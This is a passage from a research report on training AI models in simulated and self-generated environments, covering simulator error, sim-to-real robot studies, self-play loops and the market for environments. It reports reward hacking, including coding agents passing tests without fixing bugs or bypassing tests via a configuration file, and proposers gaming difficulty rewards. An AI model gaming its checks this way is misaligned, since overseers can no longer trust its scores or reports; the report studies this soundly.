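Nobody can tighten the corrected limit without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches it. In the real environment, the agent earns the full reward at every step. In the simulated copy, it has a small chance at each step of entering a state that earns nothing and that it can never leave. Some mistakes in real work are also permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a database. In most office work, though, people can notice and correct mistakes, so the loss should usually be well below the limit.

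### Why training finds the faults

Both limits depend on the simulator's largest error in any situation, which developers rarely know. They can usually measure only its average error in situations they have recorded. That average is a fair guide as long as the agent behaves as it did during the recording, but training is meant to change that behaviour. A second version of the lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* therefore adds a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data.

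Training can steer a policy towards a simulator's faults. Dann and colleagues write that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. The GRPO formula from earlier in the report shows how. Suppose that a bug affecting almost none of the recorded data gives full marks for worthless work, and that one attempt in eight triggers it while the other seven fail and get no marks. The attempt that triggers the bug gets an advantage of about +2.65, and the others get about −0.38. The program then makes the choices that led to the bug more probable. Soon most attempts exploit the bug, and it determines the result of training.

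Dann and colleagues propose to build simulators with this in mind. They describe a game between two players, in which one looks for the policy *π* whose simulated value is furthest from its real value, and the other adjusts the simulator *M̂* to shrink that difference from the real environment *M*:

*min over M̂, max over π, of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|*

In small control problems, their search method cut prediction errors in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. An AI could run such a search by itself, which supports the weak claim that AI can supply most of the realism its successors need. But the search has to compare simulated steps with real ones, so it works only where the AI can sample the real environment. An AI can easily collect samples from a piece of software, but it would struggle to collect them from a company's customers.

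### When the score is the fault

Reward hacking happens when a model gets a high score without doing the intended work. It results from a reward gap that widens as the model learns to exploit it during training. Dann and colleagues treat reward hacking as the same mathematical problem as exploiting a simulator. Two coding examples mentioned earlier are Composer's use of a leftover cache and an agent's use of a test-configuration file to get around the tests. These anecdotes show that reward hacking happens, but not how far test scores in general can drift from useful work.

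The best measurement of that drift in software is *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a codebase. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects, according to Epoch AI. An automatic grader runs tests to decide whether a model's patch has fixed the bug, whereas in a real project a maintainer decides whether to accept the patch.

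METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 bugs. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted, without being told which patches came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such judgments vary, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate for AI patches was still 24 percentage points below their test pass rate. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

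The comparison slightly disadvantages the models. They had one attempt each, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises. Some rejections were about style, and METR expects better prompting to fix many of them. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, though they would normally require tests.

One comparison within the study looks more like reward hacking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 bugs, and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed on 51. But the maintainers also found more patches from the newer model that passed the tests without properly fixing the bug, and these account for part of its higher score. Reward hacking might explain this gap between test results and actual fixes, but the comparison does not prove it because METR did not study how Anthropic trained either model.

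The gap widened with the next model, Claude 4 Opus. It passed the tests on 60 bugs, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. More of its patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly in that area. Across all five models, maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. METR calls this weak evidence, and the difference is no longer statistically significant when only models that were the best of their time are compared.

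Reed uses the maintainers' verdicts to argue that AIs isolated in a data centre would have no way to tell whether a successor that scored higher on every test was also better at the work. The study supports the premise that test scores can overstate usefulness, but it gives less support to Reed's conclusion, because the maintainers found the faults by reading the patches, and an AI reviewer can do that too. Reed's argument is stronger for work whose quality depends on what customers or voters do later.

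Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers often write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a correct solution that uses another method. Training with such a test would teach the model to avoid a valid method.

### How well simulators predict real robots

In robotics, researchers can run the same trained model in a simulator and on a physical machine and compare the scores. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Genie Sim 3.0* with a robot model called π0.5. They trained it on four tasks, such as picking out an object by colour, with four training sets for each task. They tested each of the 16 configurations 50 times in the simulator and 50 times on a real robot.

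The simulated scores closely matched the real ones. A straight line fitted to the 16 configurations had a slope of about 1.02 and an R² of 0.931, so the simulated scores accounted for 93% of the variation in the real scores. The match is less impressive than it looks, because all 16 configurations started from one model. Some tasks are harder than others in both settings, and more training data helps in both, so even a mediocre simulator could produce a fairly strong correlation.

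Averaged over the four tasks, models trained on 500 simulated demonstrations scored 0.48 in the real world, and those trained on 500 real ones scored 0.62. With 1,500 simulated demonstrations, the score rose to 0.78. Each simulated demonstration improved the model less, but the simulator could supply enough of them to make up the difference. Yin and colleagues did not train on 1,500 real demonstrations, which might have produced a still higher score. On four other tasks, models trained on simulated data did about as well as those trained on real data.

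*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) describes a harder test of five vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements, in three other simulators. The researchers compared about 11,800 simulated attempts with 1,115 real ones to see whether each simulator ranked the models in the right order. On a scale where 1 means the same order as in reality and 0 means no relationship, the simulators averaged 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. The simulator that averaged 0.58 ranked the models perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but scored 0 when they changed the lighting or blurred the images.

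The researchers blame the simulators' lack of fidelity rather than small differences between the simulated and real tasks. To check, they repeated a task of putting a banana in a box with five other objects in place of the banana, including a carrot and a hot dog. The success rates changed, but the ranking of the models did not. This is weak support because it comes from one task in one simulator and rules out only one alternative explanation.

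The other evidence for fidelity is more convincing. On real robots, unfamiliar objects caused the most failures, followed by changes of layout. Only the best of the three simulators reproduced this pattern. Giving the models a little practice in that simulator before testing them raised its ranking score from 0.70 to 0.875. But with 20 demonstrations per task, the pattern of failures matched reality less well than with no practice, apparently because the models had adapted to the simulator's quirks.

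A good simulator can therefore stand in for a real robot, at least for tabletop tasks, but some simulators predict real results poorly. The researchers could tell which were which only by comparing simulated attempts with real ones.

### Varying the simulator instead of perfecting it

Domain randomisation is a way to train a model in an inaccurate simulator. The developer varies the simulator's properties between attempts so that the real world resembles one more variant. For example, if the friction of the real floor is unknown, the robot practises on simulated floors with many levels of friction. Training aims to find the policy with the highest average score over a range of simulator settings *φ*, rather than the best score at one guess of *φ*.

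Yin and colleagues varied the textures, lighting, physics and layouts in their simulator, and they credit this variation for their robot's success outside it. But their experiment compared different amounts of data rather than different amounts of variation, so it can't show how much the variation contributed.

Zhou and colleagues ran a more direct test in software. They took a published recipe for training a 3-billion-parameter model to use tools and replaced its 4,000 clean examples with ones that had typos, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions. Accuracy on clean requests stayed about the same. Misleading descriptions now lowered accuracy by 33.1 points instead of 45.0, and failed calls lowered it by 23.1 instead of 31.5, even though the training examples included no failed calls. The model had apparently learned to persist, because it gave up without another call in 34% of its failures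 instead of 47%. The drop from duplicate tools didn't shrink.

This is some evidence that crude variation can teach a habit that helps with unfamiliar problems, though training on the exact problem helped more. When Zhou and colleagues trained only on typos and confusing sets of tools, accuracy on misleading descriptions rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. When they included misleading descriptions in a training set of the same size, accuracy reached 30.3%. On the transfer measure *t* from the previous section, the indirect training gave about 0.37 of the benefit of direct training.

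Variation is also easy to add. *AndroidReality* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, adds a layer of disturbances to an existing environment and leaves the tasks and the verifier unchanged. An AI could do the same to thousands of environments without knowing exactly how real ones behave.

Domain randomisation, which trains a model on many variants of a simulation, can replace realism when the real conditions fall within the range of variants and one policy can cope with all of them, either because the differences don't matter or because the agent can detect them and adjust. Lighting, typos and unreliable services meet these conditions. But an AI system training its successor this way would still have to know what to vary. The training could cover clients who change their minds halfway through a project only if someone thought to include them and had some idea of how they behave.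 When a simulator is consistently wrong, Liu and colleagues recommend grounding, another robotics technique, which uses some real data to learn a correction from simulated outcomes to real ones.

Varying the simulated tasks does not fix a faulty verifier. If the same weak test suite scores every variant, a trick that passes the tests without solving the task will work on all of them, and the model will learn it more thoroughly.

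## Training on self-made problems with checkable answers

In some fields, the same check scores a model in training and decides success in real use, so the reward gap largely disappears. A model can then invent its own practice problems and still get a reliable score. Because these problems don't have to resemble real work, the strong claim that a successor needs no realistic environments is most plausible in these fields.

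### Where the checker is the real thing

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and the rules of each game. Those rules determine the result of each move and who has won, and they are the same in training as in a match. AlphaZero's training environment was therefore fully realistic, although no human took part. Self-play also matched the difficulty to AlphaZero's skill, because its opponent was a copy of itself and improved at the same rate.

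Mathematics has an equally strict checker. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and the compiler checks that every step is valid. However, the compiler doesn't check that the theorem states the intended problem. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) started with 5,000 problems that software had translated from ordinary mathematics into Lean. They discarded about a third, which another model, GPT-5 mini, had classified as impossible to prove because of translation errors. Nor does the compiler check whether a theorem is worth proving, which matters once a model starts making up its own.

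AI has gone very far in fields with checkable answers. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The refutation included a machine-checked Lean proof, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture, with versions for Lean, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), Fortnow called it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far. The proofs don't show what the models were trained on, so it isn't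 possible to tell from them how much self-made problems contributed.

### A model that sets its own exercises

A theorem prover has no opponent, so something has to supply its problems. In the usual design, a language model both writes the problems, as the proposer, and attempts them, as the solver. Reinforcement learning improves it in both roles.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an early version around small computer programs. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees part of this and must work out the rest. In deduction it predicts the output, in abduction it finds an input that gives the stated output, and in induction it writes the program. A Python interpreter runs the code to find the true output and check the solver's answer.

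The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The proposer gets 0 for a problem that the solver always or never gets right. Otherwise, its reward is 1 minus the solver's average success rate. The proposer's reward is therefore highest for the hardest problems that the solver still occasionally gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The proposer would also get a high reward for a badly made problem that the solver sometimes answers correctly by luck.

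All the exercises were about code, but accuracy in mathematics rose by 10.9 percentage points for a general model with 7 billion parameters and by 15.2 for a coding model of the same size. Larger models gained more. Across mathematics and coding together, coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points.

R-Zero, another system from 2025, does without the interpreter. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, explain that its solver answers each question several times and the most common answer counts as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the proposer earns

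*1 − 2|p − ½|*

minus a penalty for near-duplicates of other questions in the batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree.

Wang and colleagues ran both methods on Qwen3-4B-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text. Its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 46.5% with Absolute Zero and to 48.9% with R-Zero. But when another group applied R-Zero to three models that had already received further training, each model's average fell by between 0.6 and 2.0 points. The early gains may therefore come largely from bringing out abilities the base model already had, as the cross-domain experiments on Qwen also suggested.

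### Why mastered tasks teach nothing

All these rewards try to keep problems at a useful difficulty, because a task on which every attempt gets the same score has no effect under GRPO. Suppose a solver has a chance *p* of success on each of eight independent attempts. The chance that it succeeds every time is *p⁸*, and the chance that it fails every time is *(1 − p)⁸*. The chance of a mixed result is therefore

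*1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸*

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed result | Attempts needed, on average, per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 104 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 30% | 94% | 8.5 |
| 50% | 99% | 8.1 |
| 90% | 57% | 14 |
| 99% | 8% | 104 |

A task that the solver has almost mastered takes about twelve times as much computing per useful group of attempts as one it solves 30% of the time. The solver also learns little from those useful groups. Most contain seven successes and one failure, so it mainly learns to avoid one mistake.

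Tasks that the model almost always fails waste just as much computing, but more attempts can make them useful. With 64 attempts instead of eight, a task with a 1% pass rate produces a mix of successes and failures 47% of the time, which helps to explain why some developers accept tasks with only one success in 64. As the model improves, a fixed set of tasks moves down the table, until nearly all of the computing goes into groups of attempts that provide no training signal.

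### Building environments instead of single problems

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Build the Environment*, addressed this problem with EvoEnv, a system in which the model writes whole environments. Each environment is a Python program that can produce any number of problems, and it has three parts:

- A generator *G* takes a random seed *σ* and a difficulty setting *δ* and produces a hidden problem *z* with a reference answer *a*, so that *(z, a) = G(σ, δ)*.
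- A prompt function *Π* turns the hidden problem into the text *x = Π(z)* that the solver reads.
- A scorer *S* takes the solver's response *y* and returns the reward *S(y, z, a)*.

In one example, the generator picks a few numbers, adds them up to get a target, and mixes them with other numbers. The solver might get the set 3, 4, 8, 10, 13 and have to find numbers in it that add up to 21. The scorer accepts 8 and 13, but also 3, 8 and 10, because it checks the sum instead of comparing the response with the stored answer.

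The method depends on writing an environment being easier than solving its problems. Some problems, like this one, are hard to solve but easy to check. Others, such as sorting a long list, are easy to write as code but hard to carry out reliably in words. Writing the environment remains easier as the model improves, because the same program can produce harder problems at a harder setting. The difficulty of sorting is rather artificial, however, because the solver has to reason without running code, whereas a model at work could usually run it.

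Before an environment can train the solver, it has to pass five levels of automatic checks:

1. The code parses and contains the expected parts.
2. It runs with several seeds and difficulty settings.
3. The same seed always produces the same problem and answer.
4. Different seeds and settings produce different problems.
5. The scorer accepts the reference answer and rejects altered, malformed or wrong-type answers, and the code that reads responses does not leak the hidden answer.

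A program can pass all five and still be wrong, for example if the prompt asks for the best route and the generator computes one that is good but not the best. The same model therefore reviews the code three times, using a worked example, and any rejection excludes the environment. Shi and colleagues tested this filter against the judgments of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, on 79 environments. A single review caught only 34% of the environments that GPT-5.4 judged faulty, while the three-review rule caught 88%. The reviews determine whether an environment enters the pool but don't affect the proposer's reward, so training does not directly teach the proposer to write code that persuades reviewers.

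Next, the solver attempts eight problems from the environment, once each, and the environment enters the pool only if the pass rate *â* is strictly between 0 and 1. The chance of getting through follows the table above, so an environment that the solver has nearly mastered rarely gets in. The proposer's reward for difficulty is

*exp(−(â − 0.3)² / 2σₐ²)*

where *σₐ* sets how quickly the reward falls away from the target of 0.3. Shi and colleagues chose a target below one half because the solver soon masters environments that start near 50%. One weakness is that a pass rate of 0.3 could mean that the solver has a 30% chance on every problem, or that it always solves 30% of them and never solves the rest. In the second case, eight attempts at any one problem would never give a mixed result.

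Finally, a novelty check compares the new environment with earlier ones. A separate, fixed model converts the prompt and the generator code into lists of numbers that represent their content. The check finds the closest earlier match for each, averages the two similarities, and rejects the environment if the result is 0.80 or more. Comparing both parts catches environments that reuse old code with a new story or reword an old task. The proposer also earns a novelty bonus, which grows when its recent work becomes repetitive.

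### What EvoEnv achieved

Shi and colleagues started each run with ten hand-written environments and trained for 100 steps. They compared EvoEnv with R-Zero and two fixed sets of tasks, one of mathematics problems (DAPO) and one of hand-made environments (RLVE). The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding.

| Model | Untrained | R-Zero | Fixed problems | Fixed environments | EvoEnv |
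|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 49.2 | 47.8 | 45.8 | 50.3 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.4 | 71.8 | 64.8 | 69.2 | 74.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 71.0 | 69.0 | 63.8 | 69.5 | 73.2 |

EvoEnv was the only method that improved all three models. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which was already strong, both fixed sets lowered the average score. Stale tasks probably explain part of that, but a fall of 7.6 points is large, and the comparison does not rule out other causes, such as training settings that suited one method better. EvoEnv's gains in science (from 65.2 to 70.2) and coding (from 59.0 to 63.2) are also uncertain, because each score comes from a single run.

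The training records support the idea that fresh tasks helped. In the Qwen3-4B-Instruct run, the solver's average training score fell from 0.88 to 0.61 as the proposer wrote harder environments, but its accuracy on 50 unfamiliar hand-made environments rose from 72.4% to 80.4%. When the training environments were fixed, that accuracy stayed near 72%. The model also got better at building environments, as the share of candidates that passed the self-checks and reviews rose from 53% to about 74%. The ten starting environments grew to 840, in at least 45 distinct types.

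The difficulty and variety of the environments both mattered. The full method raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average score on seven of the benchmarks by 2.4 points. Removing the rewards for valid, suitably difficult environments reduced the gain to 0.5 points, and removing the novelty bonus reduced it to 0.6. Removing the novelty bonus hurt science and coding most, which fits the earlier evidence that training on varied problems generalizes more widely.

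However, the generated environments were less varied than real work, and 68% of them involved number theory. Shi and colleagues limit their conclusions to tasks that a short, deterministic Python program can generate and score. They don't extend them to open-ended judgment, human preferences, long physical simulations or interactive use of tools. A run of 100 steps is also too short to show whether the improvement would last, and other loops of this kind have stopped improving after early gains.

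### Proposers that game their reward

A proposer can learn to write problems that earn a good reward but teach the solver nothing useful. In Absolute Zero, the proposer sometimes wrote programs that returned their input unchanged. Bailey and colleagues studied a less obvious form of this failure in Lean, over much longer runs than earlier work. They tried to get a 7-billion-parameter model to prove as many as possible of the 3,323 theorems left after screening. For each unsolved theorem, a proposer wrote an easier, related one. Its reward was the product of two scores, one for suitable difficulty and one for relevance and clarity. The second score came from a "Guide", a fixed copy of the starting model.

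Without the Guide, the proposer produced far more theorems of suitable difficulty, but the solver proved fewer of the target theorems. Over 80% of the proposer's theorems ended up with conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Such a statement is true if any one part is true, so adding parts may be an easy way to adjust difficulty without introducing new mathematics.

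Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the results to estimate what share of the theorems each version would eventually prove. They estimated 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a gap only slightly larger than the 1.1% by which the estimates varied when they refitted the curve to part of the data. Showing the proposer the unsolved theorems mattered more. When it wrote theorems without seeing any targets and without the Guide, the loop did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. A proposer that received no training also did worse than the full method, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that proposer could write.

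After 6.3 million attempts, the small model trained with the full method had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model could prove with four attempts at each. The small model had long practice on these particular problems and the larger one had only a few tries, so the result doesn't show that the small model is better at mathematics in general. The full method eventually proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved, which shows that self-made stepping stones can lead to proofs that direct practice misses.

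A plateau is not mathematically inevitable. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) treat theorems as points in a network. They prove that if the network is well connected, the number of proved theorems grows exponentially even when the proposer moves through it at random. The proof relies on assumptions about what a trained prover can do and how the proposer can move between theorems. In practice, proposers tend to write needlessly complicated theorems, so Chen and Li also suggest a measure of diversity to steer them away from these.

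### Labels that drift with the learner

When the most common answer counts as correct, as in R-Zero, training can reinforce a mistake. Suppose five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer and the other three are right. Under the GRPO formula, each wrong attempt gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each right one about −1.29. The wrong answer then becomes more common in the next round, which raises the model's score even though the model has become less accurate.

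Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested whether better rewards or better filtering prevents this. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs it wrote itself. Some runs rewarded the solver for matching the true output, and others for agreeing with its own other attempts. Some runs also had a filter that ran each program twice and admitted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times. They repeated the experiment in a very simple language whose programs always give one definite whole number.

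| Filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | True output | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | Under 1% | 18–38% |

In Python, the solver learned only with the filter, whichever reward it got. Without the filter, training collapsed because the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays a number, so even the true output was a poor training signal. When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its attempts, they converged on the same wrong answers within about 200 steps. They converged faster when the proposer had access to the true outputs, because it then wrote tidier problems, which were easier to agree on.

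Pu and colleagues conclude that which problems enter the training pool matters more than how the solver is scored on them. This holds for Python but less clearly for the simple language, where rewarding true outputs was enough to prevent a collapse but produced little learning. In both cases, the loop relied on something other than the model's own judgment. The filter works by running the code, so a field with no equivalent of an interpreter would need another way to exclude bad problems.

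In runs with the agreement reward, they also let through a fraction of the faulty programs. When 5% got through, agreement in training began to diverge from accuracy, but test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. It was still 65.1% when 20% got through, and had dropped to 0.4% when 40% did. At the 40% level, the average on a broader set of tests was still slightly above where it started, so an AI that supervised its successor's training only through broad benchmarks could miss the collapse.

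Even with the perfect filter, the model stopped improving after step 440. It learned quickly for the first 160 steps, then more slowly by reusing old problems. By the end, under 1% of the proposer's output was usable. Letting in some faulty programs did not help, and Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems instead.

### Too little that is new

A closed loop starts with a trained model and adds no facts from outside, so it may seem surprising that it can learn at all. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, explain this by taking the learner's limits into account. Imagine compressing the training data *X* with a predictive model *P*, chosen from those that fit within the learner's size and computing time. The best choice minimises

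*|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]*

The first term is the length of the description of *P* and measures the structure that the learner can pick up. The second measures what still looks random to the learner. Programs that return their input contain almost no structure, while problems far beyond the learner's ability look like noise. Useful problems lie between these extremes, and which problems are useful changes as the learner improves.

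The rules of chess already determine which moves are best, and the axioms of mathematics determine what follows from them, but working out the consequences takes computation. A loop can therefore turn computing time into knowledge. Customers' unrevealed preferences, which Reed gives as an example, don't follow from anything the model already has. Liu and colleagues argue that lasting improvement requires the proposer and verifier to improve along with the solver, the model's capacity to grow, and the system to seek out new information.

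Wang and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement. After each round of training, they fitted a small language model to the text of that round's problems and answers, then measured how well it predicted the next round's text. Let *L(D)* be its average prediction error per token on a set of texts *D*. The information gain in round *t* is

*Cₜ = L(Dₜ) − L(Dₜ₋₁)*

with the small model fitted to round *t − 1*. When *Cₜ* is near zero, the new round looks much like the old one. In a 15-round run of R-Zero, *Cₜ* reached zero in round 3, accuracy peaked in round 4, and the model then became both less accurate and less varied.

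| Round | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in eight | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

The third column shows that by round 15 the model could no longer solve many problems even with eight attempts, so it hadn't merely become less consistent. Performance rose, levelled off and declined under all six self-training methods that Wang and colleagues tracked, and *Cₜ* fell below a warning threshold one to four rounds before each peak. Stopping when *Cₜ* stayed low for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% for running all 15 rounds. Stopping early avoids the decline but doesn't extend the improvement. *Cₜ* also counts any change as new, whether or not it is useful, so when Wang and colleagues select outside data,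 they add a separate test for problems that resemble the model's mistakes.

The proposer's tendencies also limit how new its problems are. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, asked several leading models for 1,000 problems each and estimated how many distinct kinds of request the results contained. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5 produced the most varied problems, equivalent to 12 and 11 kinds. With a whole dataset of examples, the figure was 29, more than the 20 in the examples. In a separate self-training experiment, two mathematics models improved by about 3 and 5 points over three rounds and then gained little or got worse.

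### Collapse on good problems

Training can also collapse on problems written by humans. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on human-written programming tasks and used a program to check its answers. The model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. Training had narrowed its behaviour until little of its original coding ability remained. When Lin restarted training from the version saved at step 50, the model reached 81% again after 20 more steps, but when Lin restarted from the version saved at step 150, it ended at 0%.

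The long run was a single trial with REINFORCE, a simpler training method than GRPO. In repeated tests with ten short runs in a row, GRPO raised the average final success rate from 11.8% to 20.7%, but each run still ended about 17 points below its peak. Penalties for moving too far from an earlier version of the model didn't help.

Lin's experiment shows that the same pattern can appear with good tasks and a sound checker, so artificial problems are not necessarily to blame when self-training fails. Other long runs have avoided it. Bailey and colleagues' solver kept improving on its target theorems while generating over 6 billion tokens. They used a variant of REINFORCE that learns only from tasks the solver gets right at most half of the time. With a different method, the solver's attempts became nearly identical, pass rates bunched at 0 and 1, and the proposer had nothing to learn from.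 Developers can apparently prevent some collapses by choosing a better algorithm, but if a loop has run out of new problems, they have to find a better source of them.

### What the successful loops took from outside

Researchers call these systems self-improving even when they use outside help. The definition in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires the loop to run without continuous human supervision but allows teacher models, verifiers and other external components. The most successful loops used several such components.

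| System | What decided correctness | Other outside input |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules of the game | A learning and search method designed by people |
| Absolute Zero | A Python interpreter | A model trained on human text; three types of exercise chosen by people |
| EvoEnv | Python code that the model wrote and the system checked | A pretrained model; ten hand-written environments, with a minimum share of 20% of the active pool reserved for them; a separate model for the novelty check |
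| Bailey and colleagues' loop | Lean | A pretrained model; 3,323 target theorems, mostly from human collections; GPT-5 mini to screen them; 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini to teach the Guide its format; scoring rules that the researchers refined by reading its output |
| Wang and colleagues' loop | The solver's most common answer | A pretrained model; in an optional last stage, outside problems that added 2.1 points to the mathematics average |

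A company's existing models could supply much of what is listed in the last column. Two of the inputs to Bailey and colleagues' loop already came from other AI models, and a capable model could probably write ten starter environments or refine a scoring guide. This supports the weak claim (that AI can provide most of what its successor needs) for fields with a good checker.

A checker is harder to replace. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement has worked best with the strongest checkers. They ranked formal proof checkers highest and a model's unaided judgment of its own work lowest. Yu and colleagues likewise found that self-play research is concentrated in fields with checkable answers. They also tested nine models as judges on pairs of answers in which the worse one was longer, better formatted or more confident.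 Without written criteria, no model picked the better answer more than 54% of the time on average. With criteria, the averages rose to between 64% and 84%, which still leaves many errors for a proposer or solver to exploit.

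## Building realistic software environments, by hand and with AI

No compiler can check a hotel booking or an expense report the way Lean checks a proof. To train a model on office work, a developer has to copy the software people use for it, fill the copy with plausible records, write tasks and decide what counts as success. People used to do nearly all of this, but AI systems can now do much of it for a few dollars. This matters for the weak claim because so much real work is done with software.

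### Who builds environments and what they charge

AI companies build some environments themselves and buy the rest. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 specialist sellers in January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. (Patel is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis.) Some sellers hire developers overseas to reproduce websites such as DoorDash. Others, such as Mechanize, specialise in software engineering tasks. Engineers build the software, but the tasks usually come from people who know the job. Mercor, Surge and similar firms recruit finance professionals, doctors and lawyers to write tasks, expected solutions and grading criteria, typically on contracts of at least three months.

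A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees estimated that a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. Single tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000, though a very complex software task can reach $20,000. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to develop ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, three hundred would cost about $6 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models.

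Estimates of total spending on environments differ widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, likely to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even at the top of that range, $90 million growing fivefold would be $450 million, less than half of what Anthropic reportedly discussed. Wing VC has a stake in this market because it helped fund Bespoke Labs, an environment company that raised $40 million in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Both estimates are small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

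Larger firms moved into environment building during the year. Mercor bought the environment builder Deeptune in July (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). In August, Google proposed a $1.5 billion deal for Mechanize's technology and staff (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal*). In October, the training company micro1 said it would spend $1 billion on company data for practice environments, according to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026). Plato pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations, in fields such as accounting, customer support and healthcare administration.

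### Finding experts and managing them

Peter McIntyre, chief executive of Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise severely limits how fast companies can build environments. His company's environments train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. The tasks have to come from people who are very good at such attacks, and few are available to hire. McIntyre thinks many other fields have the same shortage, and he warned that companies that rush will "just produce slop". Recording experts at work does not solve the shortage yet, because the recordings are too unstructured for current training methods.

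A founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed disagreed, saying that finding experts was not that hard but managing them and controlling quality was. A researcher at another company described having to check that contractors weren't secretly using language models to write their tasks.

Both accounts come from people who sell or build environments, and they may be describing different fields, since the world has millions of accountants but very few leading prompt-injection attackers. McIntyre's example is more worrying for AI systems training their successors, because the most valuable tasks are at the edge of what models can do, and fewer people are qualified to write those. But an AI that became an excellent attacker could relieve this particular shortage, since a program can often check whether an attack worked.

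### What a billion dollars would buy

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated OpenAI's 2025 spending at about $30 billion. He thought a twentieth of such a budget was a reasonable amount to spend on environments, which could easily come to $1 billion.

| Price per environment | Number that $1 billion buys |
|---|---|
| $100 (about an hour of an engineer's time) | 10 million |
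| $1,000 | 1 million |
| $10,000 | 100,000 |

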